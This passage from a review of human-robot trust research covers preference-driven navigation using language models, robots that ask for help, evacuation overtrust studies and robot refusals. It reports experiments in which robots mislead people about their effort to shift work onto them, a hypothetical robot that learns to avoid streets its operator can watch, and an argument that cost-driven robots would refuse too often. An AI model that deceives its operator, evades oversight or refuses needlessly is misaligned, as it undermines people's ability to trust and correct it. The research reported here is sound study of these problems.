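One sentence from the operator can replace dozens of interrupted commands, provided that the robot can turn the words into numbers that control its movement. Sethuraman and colleagues do this for an indoor robot in four steps:

1. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, describes the view from the robot's camera. It lists the type of room, the lighting, the objects and their rough distances, and whether anyone is present.
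2. A language model combines this description with the operator's instruction to write a rule and the conditions under which it applies. It adds the rule to a stored list, and changes or deletes earlier rules that conflict with it.
3. Another language model picks out the stored rules that fit the current view and converts them into four weights between 0 and 1. These are for taking a short path, keeping away from objects, keeping away from people, and speed.
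4. A navigation policy, which is software trained in advance by trial and error, uses the weights to choose how fast to drive and turn. Because it takes the weights as an input, it can follow new ones without further training.

For example, an operator might tell the robot to stay as far from people as possible. In the experiments, the weight for distance from people then rose to at least 0.8 whenever the camera showed a person. The robot stores the rule and applies it when the conditions return, so the operator doesn't have to repeat the instruction. This is an important advantage over the inverse trust estimate, because the robot can change its behaviour when the scene changes, before anyone gets annoyed.

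The researchers tested a Toyota robot in an office, a home kitchen and a supermarket, with five runs for each instruction and five with no instruction.

| Place and instruction | Measure | No instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office: keep away from people | Distance from people | 1.01 m | 1.25 m |
| Kitchen: keep away from people | Distance from people | 1.42 m | 2.01 m |
| Supermarket: keep away from people | Distance from people | 0.94 m | 1.23 m |
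| Office: go slowly near people | Speed | 0.23 m/s | 0.09 m/s |
| Kitchen: take an efficient route | Path length | 3.26 m | 2.96 m |
| Supermarket: keep away from glass bottles | Distance from bottles | 0.94 m | 1.06 m |

Every measure changed in the intended direction, yet the kitchen result could still disappoint an operator. The "efficient" path was 9% shorter, but the robot's average speed fell from 0.24 to 0.09 metres per second. Dividing length by speed gives a journey of about 33 seconds instead of 14, so an operator who asked for efficiency because they were in a hurry would have been better off not giving the instruction.

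The steps also varied in accuracy. On 70 photographs of rooms, the vision-language model chosen for the robot identified the type of room 98.6% of the time but found only 53.6% of the labelled objects. For the third step, the researchers compared the weights from four language models with weights they had written by hand for 27 scenes. Each weight runs from 0 to 1, and the best model had an average error of 0.10 and the worst 0.44. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now several generations old, so newer ones may well do better.

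In one study, 24 participants looked at pictures of rooms, said how they would want a robot to move there, and rated the resulting rules and explanations. The ratings were favourable, and rules from the better of two models averaged 6.35 out of 7 for ease of interpretation. However, participants did not see a robot act on their instructions. A rule could have seemed right to them and still produced a drive they disliked, as might have happened with the kitchen robot's slow "efficient" route.

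Processing takes time too. Describing the scene took about 10 seconds on average, updating the rules 6 and calculating the weights 3. Meanwhile, the robot keeps moving with its old weights. At the 0.23 metres per second it averaged in the office, it would travel more than 4 metres before a new instruction took effect, farther than the whole office route. If the scene changed but the rules did not, the delay would be about 13 seconds, during which a city robot driving at 3.5 metres per second would cover 45 metres. A separate collision-avoidance system would have to protect any pedestrian who appeared in that time.

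Sethuraman and colleagues warn that a model may falsely detect a person or miss one, which would change the weights unexpectedly. They suggest checking several models' outputs against one another. They also think the robot should ask the operator which instruction to keep when a new one conflicts with an old one, instead of leaving the choice to a language model.

The method assumes that operators know what they want and can say it. This is doubtful when people misjudge their own driving, but more plausible when they give an instruction such as "slow down". Operators would also have to mention any conditions that a camera can't show, such as urgency.

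### Learning when to ask for help

If the operator doesn't say what they want, the robot can ask, but frequent questions take up the time that an autonomous robot is supposed to save. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to ask its supervisor for help only when the help was likely to make a difference. The help was a waypoint on the map, but a robot that asks about preferences has to make a similar judgement about when to ask.

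The software repeatedly decides whether the robot should continue alone or ask a person for help. It uses the robot's recent movements, the area it has explored, the time since its last request and a map of nearby obstacles. During training, it also learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how useful a person's help would be. For example, the robot should ask for help if it is stuck in a dead end where people have usually been able to guide it out, but carry on if it will probably free itself or if people rarely manage to help in such places.

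The training data came from 134 simulated explorations, including those in the earlier study of how novices and experienced users supervise a robot, and the researchers added simulated interventions. A step that increased the explored area earned 1 point and a step that didn't lost 1. When a person responded to a request and the robot then made progress, the reward was

1 + 10 / (1 + e^(−*extra area*))

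with the area in square metres. An extra 2 square metres would earn 9.8 points, and no amount could earn more than 11. A request lost a point if the person's help achieved nothing, or if nobody helped and the robot made progress anyway. The software therefore learned to make requests that led to more exploration, with only a small penalty for disturbing someone unnecessarily.

Jiang and colleagues then asked 20 people, mostly novices, to supervise a four-legged Spot robot as it explored an outdoor site. Each person completed three ten-minute sessions in random order. In one, the robot never asked for help. In another, it followed fixed rules, such as asking when it had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds. In the third, it used the learned method. Participants also had to check the labels on objects the robot had detected, so they could not watch the robot all the time.

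| Average result | No requests | Fixed rules | Learned requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Requests in ten minutes | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Requests that led to help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload (higher is worse) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust in the robot | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The robot explored 14% more with learned requests than with the fixed rules, and participants reported a lower workload. The differences in the number and success of requests only just reached statistical significance. Trust did not differ significantly between the three sessions. Average trust was highest with the fixed rules, which the researchers suggest may be because people could easily understand why a robot that had stopped moving was asking for help.

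In simulations with both novice and expert supervisors, the learned method also outperformed a fixed rule that used the same two predictions. To check that the help itself was useful, the researchers replayed 40 situations with and without it, and the robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help.

These results support choosing carefully when to ask, but they don't show that the robot learned what its supervisor wanted. The software treats a larger explored area as better for every supervisor. If a supervisor wanted the robot to search one room thoroughly, the robot could still earn points by moving on. The software also didn't change during the sessions, and Jiang and colleagues leave learning during use and adapting to individual users for future work.

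Even the learned method made about one request a minute, which would be too many for an operator who directs several robots. About four requests in eleven did not lead to help and progress. A system that combined these requests with an inverse trust estimate would need to exclude the interventions it had asked for from that estimate. Otherwise, the robot would count each useful answer as a sign of dissatisfaction.

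### When a question is worth asking

The two routes through the city show how a robot could decide whether to ask about a preference. Suppose the robot doesn't know whether the parcel of the operator who prefers speed contains books or acid. The penalties, in seconds of delay, are the same as in the original example.

| Cargo | Fast route | Slow route |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80 | 182 |
| Hazardous | 560 | 230 |
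| Average if both are equally likely | 320 | 206 |

If the robot doesn't ask, it should take the slow route, which has an average penalty of 206 seconds. If it asks, it can take the fast route with books and the slow one with acid, which lowers the average to 155. It should therefore ask unless the operator would rather lose 51 seconds than answer the question. If the robot is already 99% sure that the cargo is ordinary, the answer is worth only about three seconds, so it should drive without asking.

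This calculation needs a probability for each kind of cargo, which the robot can estimate from past deliveries. The calculation doesn't help with a hazard the robot has no reason to consider, since the robot would calculate that there was nothing to ask about.

### Comparing the methods

None of these experiments changed what an operator wanted partway through a run and measured how long the robot took to adapt. The comparison below therefore relies on how each method works and on results from operators whose wishes stayed the same.

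| Method | How soon the robot can change | Burden on the operator | In a situation it has never met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse trust without cases | After at least five failed commands for each behaviour it rejects | Interrupting bad drives, possibly hundreds | Continues as before until the operator objects, then searches |
| Inverse trust with cases | Often after rejecting one behaviour | Fewer interruptions once the robot has experience | Tries what worked in earlier searches, then searches |
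| Spoken instructions | After about 19 seconds for a new instruction, or 13 for a change of scene | Putting the preference into words | Can follow a new instruction at once, but may not recognise the situation next time |
| Learned requests for help | When the operator responds | About one request a minute in the experiment | Asks if the trouble resembles trouble in its training |

A robot can also learn reward weights from the operator's choices, as the robot did in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*. This method would fall between the first two methods and spoken instructions, because the robot can learn without having to fail. Calibrated features would need a session of questions beforehand.

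Each method would have a different weakness on an icy street. A robot that relied on inverse trust would start at the speed its operator had accepted on dry roads, and would probably not slow down until it had slid into something. An operator who knew about the ice in time could prevent this with a spoken instruction to take care on ice. The robot would then take care on the next icy street too, unless the vision-language model failed to recognise it. The learned requests might not help at all, because a robot sliding along quickly is still covering new ground.

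It would make sense for the city robot to combine these methods. The operator could state the cargo and urgency when giving the command, and the robot could ask about them if the operator left them out and they were likely to change the route. Interruptions would then be useful mainly as a sign that this information was out of date. After one unexpected interruption, instead of waiting for four more, the robot could ask whether the operator wanted a different destination, a different speed or just a pause. If nobody had time to answer, the robot would meanwhile need to drive in a safe way that the designer had chosen in advance.

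## When doing what the operator prefers is not trustworthy

All these methods aim to give operators what they want, but a behaviour that an operator wants may not deserve their trust, because the operator is wrong about the robot or because somebody else could get hurt. Floyd and colleagues call a behaviour trustworthy if the operator would trust it, so by their definition a robot that behaves as the operator wants has done everything required of it, even in these cases.

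### How the definition affects the argument

If we define "trustworthy" as "preferred by the operator", then "trustworthy behaviour depends on context" means only that preferences depend on context. That could be false, since every operator could want the same drive on every delivery, but it is true as soon as two operators want different things, whatever the robot's safety record. Under this definition, operators also can't be wrong about which behaviour is trustworthy, any more than they can be wrong about which music they like.

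If trustworthy behaviour has to deserve trust, it depends on the facts as well as the operator's preferences. Suppose the speed-minded operator with hazardous cargo, who would accept 5,000 seconds of delay to avoid a collision, believes that the fast route has a 2% risk of a collision when the real risk is 10%.

| Route | Cost as the operator sees it | Real cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 60 + 100 = 160 | 60 + 500 = 560 |
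| Slow | 180 + 50 = 230 | 180 + 50 = 230 |

The operator asks for the fast route, which is more than twice as bad as the slow one by the operator's own standards. If they learned the real risk, they would change their mind, even though they would still care about the same things.

Which behaviour deserves trust can still depend on context, but no behaviour deserves it just because the operator asks for it.

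### People who followed a robot that had failed

The best-known evidence that people misjudge robots comes from a staged fire. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, had a robot lead people to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. The robot was labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side and controlled by a hidden researcher. Most of the volunteers were students who did not know the purpose of the experiment, according to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016). For half of the 26 people in the main experiment, the robot navigated badly on the way, in some runs entering the wrong room and circling twice.

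The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the way they had come in. All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it perform badly minutes earlier.

The team tried other failures on 16 more people. For some, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said it had broken down. During the emergency, it pointed six others to a dark room partly blocked by furniture. Gizmodo reported that two of them squeezed past the furniture into the room, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left through the emergency exit. All six said afterwards they would not trust the robot again.

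Robinette reported in R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) that 37 of the 42 participants followed the robot, two waited with it and three took the marked exit. Wagner and colleagues later gave a slightly different count, in which 27 of the 29 people whose robot had failed followed it or stood by it, as did all 13 whose robot had not failed.

These figures show that people relied on the robot, but it is less clear that they trusted it. When asked, 81% said that following the robot meant they trusted it, so they may have inferred their trust from what they had just done. Many had not noticed the exit sign. Some attributed the smoke to the experiment, and others did not feel in immediate danger. According to a column in Communications of the ACM, most participants said they followed the robot because it knew more than they did, or because nobody would program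 it to mislead people.

Following the robot wasn't clearly a mistake in the main experiment, either. The robot pointed to a real exit, and someone who sees smoke may reasonably suspect that the fire is on the way they came in. The dark room is better evidence of overtrust, but only six people faced that choice. People may also follow any bright signal in a smoky hallway, so it would help to know how they would have responded to an illuminated arrow instead of a robot.

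In later experiments with unexpected alarms, most people also followed the robot. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot Guided Evacuation* (2023), about 95% of participants followed a robot towards a distant and less familiar exit. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* repeated a physical evacuation experiment in virtual reality, and found that people's choice of exit and trust in the robot closely matched those in the original.

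Online simulations have produced nearly the opposite result. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020), a robot in a simulated office took a figure-of-eight route around cubicles on the way to a meeting room. When an emergency began, the robot pointed one way and a crowd of animated people ran the other. In an earlier run, in which the robot gave no explanation, about 12% of participants followed it and 78% followed the crowd. In *Red or blue door* (2024), 75 people searched a virtual maze with a drone, and so few took its advice that the researchers had to abandon their planned analysis.

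So people don't follow unreliable robots in every situation. The crowd gave the online participants an obvious alternative, whereas those in the staged fire came out of a room and saw smoke and a robot. The online participants were also in no danger and could think calmly about the robot's earlier mistakes.

In *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues describe a virtual-reality experiment that could settle some of these questions. Participants first explore a building freely and learn that they can leave by any exit, so they have no reason to think they must follow the robot. In a second building, the robot makes two obvious navigation errors before a gunman attacks. The robot then recommends hiding, although people are escaping through nearby exits, and finally leads the way towards a distant exit near the gunman. For some participants, the robot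 instead switches itself off when the attack begins, which shows what people do without its advice.

Floyd and colleagues could reply that evacuees are not operators. An operator can stop the robot, has usually seen it work many times and is rarely in a smoke-filled building. These differences should prevent some mistakes, but the professional crew of the *Royal Majesty* still relied on a faulty navigation system for a day.

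A better reply is that only informed preferences count, meaning what operators would want if they knew how well the robot performs. This resolves the hazardous delivery case, but it means the robot can't judge its own trustworthiness by counting interruptions. If the evacuation robot had treated each person who followed it as a completed command, its inverse trust estimate would have reached the threshold of +5 after five people, even if it had got lost with each of them earlier.

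### Robots that mislead people

A robot can also increase trust by changing what people believe about it. Nayyar and colleagues found that 12% of participants followed a silent robot. When the robot asked people to follow it, 22% did, and when it added "because I am a robot", 25% did, but neither figure was significantly higher than for the silent robot. Significantly more followed when the reason was "because I am an emergency robot" (32%) or "because I know the closest exit" (44%). But the two exits were equally far away, so the most persuasive reason was misleading.

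The researchers wrote those messages, but a robot can also arrive at misleading behaviour by itself. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, studied robots that know a person's aims when the person doesn't know theirs. In one example, a person and a robot set a table in two rounds. Either can carry up to two plates per round, but they can't both carry plates in the same round. At the end, each scores one point for every plate on the table, whoever carried it, and loses points for their own effort in each round:

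effort penalty = effort weight × (plates carried)²

The person's effort weight is 0.25 and the robot's is 0.2. The table compares a person who knows the robot's weight with one who has to guess it and assumes that the robot isn't trying to influence them.

| Person | Robot carries | Person carries | Plates on table | Robot's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the robot's weight | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 4 | 2.4 | 4 |
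| Trusts the robot | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 3 | 2.8 | 2 |

The robot brings only one plate at first, which leads the trusting person to believe that carrying plates takes the robot more effort than it does. The person then carries two. The robot gains 0.4 points, the person loses 2, and the table is one plate short. A suspicious person is protected only if they already have good reason to think the robot's effort weight is low. If they think a wide range of weights is equally likely, the same trick works even when they know the robot may be trying to influence them.

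Losey and Sadigh also tested a misleading robot on ten volunteers, who used a keyboard to balance a pendulum on a simulated cart. The robot could push the cart too, and was meant to keep the pendulum upright and the person involved. It helped throughout in five trials, but in another five it unbalanced the pendulum at the start so that the person would take over.

The trick worked. People controlled the cart for significantly more of the time, but the pendulum was upright for less of the time. Their agreement that the robot wanted to keep the pendulum upright fell from 5.60 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. Yet they felt they understood the misleading robot about as well as the helpful one, so an operator in their position might see no reason to ask questions.

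Such a robot might sometimes be good for people. Patients in rehabilitation need to make an effort, and a robot that helps too much can hold them back. In another of Losey and Sadigh's simulations, a person and a robot pushed a table towards a goal. The robot first pulled it the wrong way, which convinced the person to do more of the work, and both did better than when the robot always pushed forwards. But Losey and Sadigh did not test a robot that told the person how much work it was willing to do, which might have helped both without misleading anyone.

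A useful test is whether people would still approve if they knew what the robot was doing. Patients who had agreed that their robot should sometimes hold back probably would, but the person who carried two plates for a robot that could easily have carried them probably wouldn't.

A robot that learns from interruptions could mislead its operator without modelling what the operator believes. Suppose the city robot often clips kerbs, and the operator stops it whenever the camera shows this. On streets with a poor video link, the operator sees nothing and lets every drive finish. If the robot can choose its own streets, it will learn to prefer those where the operator can't see it.

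### Bystanders

Even an operator who knows all the facts and has not been misled may want something that endangers other people. Suppose an operator in a hurry sends the city robot along a 300-metre street beside a school. The drive takes 100 seconds at 3 metres per second and 50 seconds at 6. The risk of hitting a pedestrian is 0.01% at the lower speed and 0.2% at the higher one. An accident would be as bad for the operator as 5,000 seconds of delay, and the pedestrian's injury would add harm equal to another 100,000 seconds.

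| Costs included | 3 metres per second | 6 metres per second |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's only | 100 + 0.5 = 100.5 | 50 + 10 = 60 |
| The operator's and the pedestrian's | 100 + 10.5 = 110.5 | 50 + 210 = 260 |

The operator prefers the higher speed, and a robot that learned this operator's weights perfectly would choose it. But the pedestrian bears most of the risk and gains nothing from the 50 seconds saved.

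People sometimes expose others to risks from a robot. The column in Communications of the ACM describes an experiment by Booth and colleagues in which a robot waited at the locked door of a student dormitory and asked to come in. Thirteen of the 15 people who suspected it might be a bomb threat let it in anyway, although a bomb would have endangered everyone inside.

One reply is that fixed safety limits can protect bystanders, with the operator's preferences applying only within those limits. A speed limit outside the school would be enough for an ordinary parcel, but it is harder to defend if the robot is carrying medicine to somebody who can't breathe. If each second matters ten times as much, the combined harm from delay and the pedestrian's injury is 1,010.5 at the lower speed and 710 at the higher one, so the higher speed is better.

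The right speed therefore depends on how urgently the patient needs the medicine, not on how rushed the operator is. Even this calculation is disputable, because it lets a benefit to one person outweigh a danger to another. The pedestrian could object that they never agreed to take a risk for a stranger.

### Operators who disagree

When two operators share a robot, it may be unable to do what both prefer. With ordinary cargo, the two operators in the route example would accept delays of 200 and 2,000 seconds to avoid a collision. If the robot used the average of 1,100, which is below the switching ratio of 1,333, it would take the fast route. But if the cautious operator claimed to accept 2,500 seconds, the average would rise to 1,350 and the robot would take the slow route. Averaging therefore gives operators a reason to exaggerate, so the robot can no longer rely on the preferences they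 report.

A simpler solution is for the robot to follow whoever is in command. Disagreements and changes of command would then be further examples of how trustworthy behaviour depends on context. After a change of command, the robot should restart its inverse trust estimate, because it can learn little about what the new operator wants from commands that satisfied the previous one.

The rule that a robot should do what its operator prefers determines whom the robot obeys, but not which behaviour deserves trust. Under that rule, if a reckless operator took over from a careful one at noon, driving fast past the school would become "trustworthy", although it would be just as dangerous to pedestrians as before.

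There may also be no single person in command of everything. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, point out that a rescue team usually works under a command hierarchy, and that people outside the team may need to trust the robot too. They want teams to agree before a mission on who is responsible for which decisions, what the robot may do and when it should hand control to a person. Teams that form during an emergency have little time for this, so Webb and Hunt suggest that emergency services and armed forces could each standardise these arrangements.

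### When a robot should refuse, and what it costs

If the operator's choice puts only their own time and property at risk, the robot can warn them and then do as they ask, since they may have information it lacks. It has more reason to refuse when someone who hasn't accepted the risk could be seriously hurt, especially if the operator can't see that person. Even then, the robot may not have to refuse outright. Outside the school, it could report that there are children at the crossing, slow down and ask the operator to confirm the speed.

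Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, measured how a robot's refusal affects trust. They had 38 people play a firefighting game of about 20 minutes with a robot teammate. Players could put out some fires alone but needed the robot for others. Halfway through, the robot declined to help with one of these shared fires for 30 seconds because it was helping someone else leave the building, which the player could not see. The robot told half of the players only "I'm busy" and told the others that it had to help someone evacuate first.

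| Average trust (1 to 10) | "I'm busy" | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after the refusal | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| End of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

The explanation did little to prevent the initial drop in trust, but trust then recovered almost completely. Without an explanation, only about half of the lost trust returned. The final difference between the groups was statistically significant.

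A longer questionnaire, given before and after the game, provides weaker support for explanations. Trust fell by 6.4 points in the "I'm busy" group and by 5.8 points in the group that received an explanation. Only the first fall was statistically significant, but the two were almost the same size. However, players who received an explanation rated the robot higher after the game than before on integrity and on acting as part of the team, while the other group's ratings on both fell.

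Webb and Hunt describe an earlier experiment in which people searched a large area with two robots and the researchers deliberately interrupted communication with the robots. One participant complained that "once you've broken the trust, there is no trust". The firefighting game suggests that this is too pessimistic when a robot has a good reason for what it did and gives that reason.

The game doesn't fully measure how much trust a robot can lose by refusing. The robot refused each player only once, always for a good reason. Players might be less forgiving of a robot that left a fire burning because it wrongly detected a person in danger. Players also had to use the robot for some fires, so the results can't show whether they would otherwise have relied on it less. Since the robot refused every player, there was no comparison group to show how much trust would have grown if it had always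 obeyed.

A robot that considered only the immediate consequences might refuse far too often. Suppose a needless refusal wastes a minute, while a justified one prevents harm as bad as ten hours of delay. Refusing then seems worthwhile whenever the chance that someone is in danger exceeds about 1 in 600. But an operator who faced hundreds of needless refusals for each justified one would probably disable the robot's ability to refuse, and it would no longer prevent that harm.

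An inverse trust estimate would create the opposite problem if it counted each refused command as a failure. Five justified refusals in a row could then make the robot abandon a careful behaviour it had just adopted. To avoid this, the designer would have to leave refusals out of the estimate and have someone check later whether they were justified.

Webb and Hunt prefer that robots not make some of these decisions alone. For example, if a robot ordered to watch a building finds a civilian who needs help getting out, they think it should ideally leave the choice to a human teammate. The robot in the firefighting game made a similar choice by itself. Asking the player would have respected their authority but taken time, and the player could not see the person who needed help.

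### Aiming for enough trust

Webb and Hunt propose that a robot should aim for sufficient trust, which they call "satisficing" trust, rather than maximise its operator's trust. If it had to maximise trust, every refusal and every admission of a fault would count against it. The amount of trust needed depends on the task and the situation. A slow rover mapping an empty building can work on its own if its team trusts it. But an unreliable drone near civilians may need more trust than it can or should obtain. In that case, a person should take more control rather than have the drone try to win more trust.

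During a mission, the robot would estimate its teammates' trust from signs such as how often they give it tasks, how closely they watch it and how often they override it. If trust fell too low for the next task, the robot could explain itself, or the team could give a person more control so that the task requires less trust. This is only an outline of a system. One sign Webb and Hunt suggest is how closely people's movements match a robot's. This was related to changes in trust in their experiment with 22 people, but it may not work as well with other teams and robots.

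Someone also has to decide how much trust is enough. If players in the firefighting game needed an average trust of 6 out of 10 to keep working with the robot, both groups had enough by the end, so the explanation made no practical difference. If they needed 7, only the group that received an explanation had enough.

A minimum level of trust doesn't prevent overtrust. The people in the staged fire trusted the robot enough to cooperate with it, even when it pointed some of them towards a dark room. Designers therefore also need an upper limit on trust, based on what the robot can do. If a task needs more trust than the robot's performance justifies, a person should do it. Webb and Hunt allow for this with "trust dampening", which includes timely warnings that a task may be too difficult for the robot. Robinette likewise concluded from the staged fire that robots must be able to tell people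 when not to trust them.

Warnings work only if the robot detects its own fault and people act on the warning. In the staged fire, some participants followed the robot even after an experimenter had told them it was broken. If a guide robot detects a fault during a fire, it might do better to turn off its lights and lower its arms, so that people are more likely to notice the exit signs.
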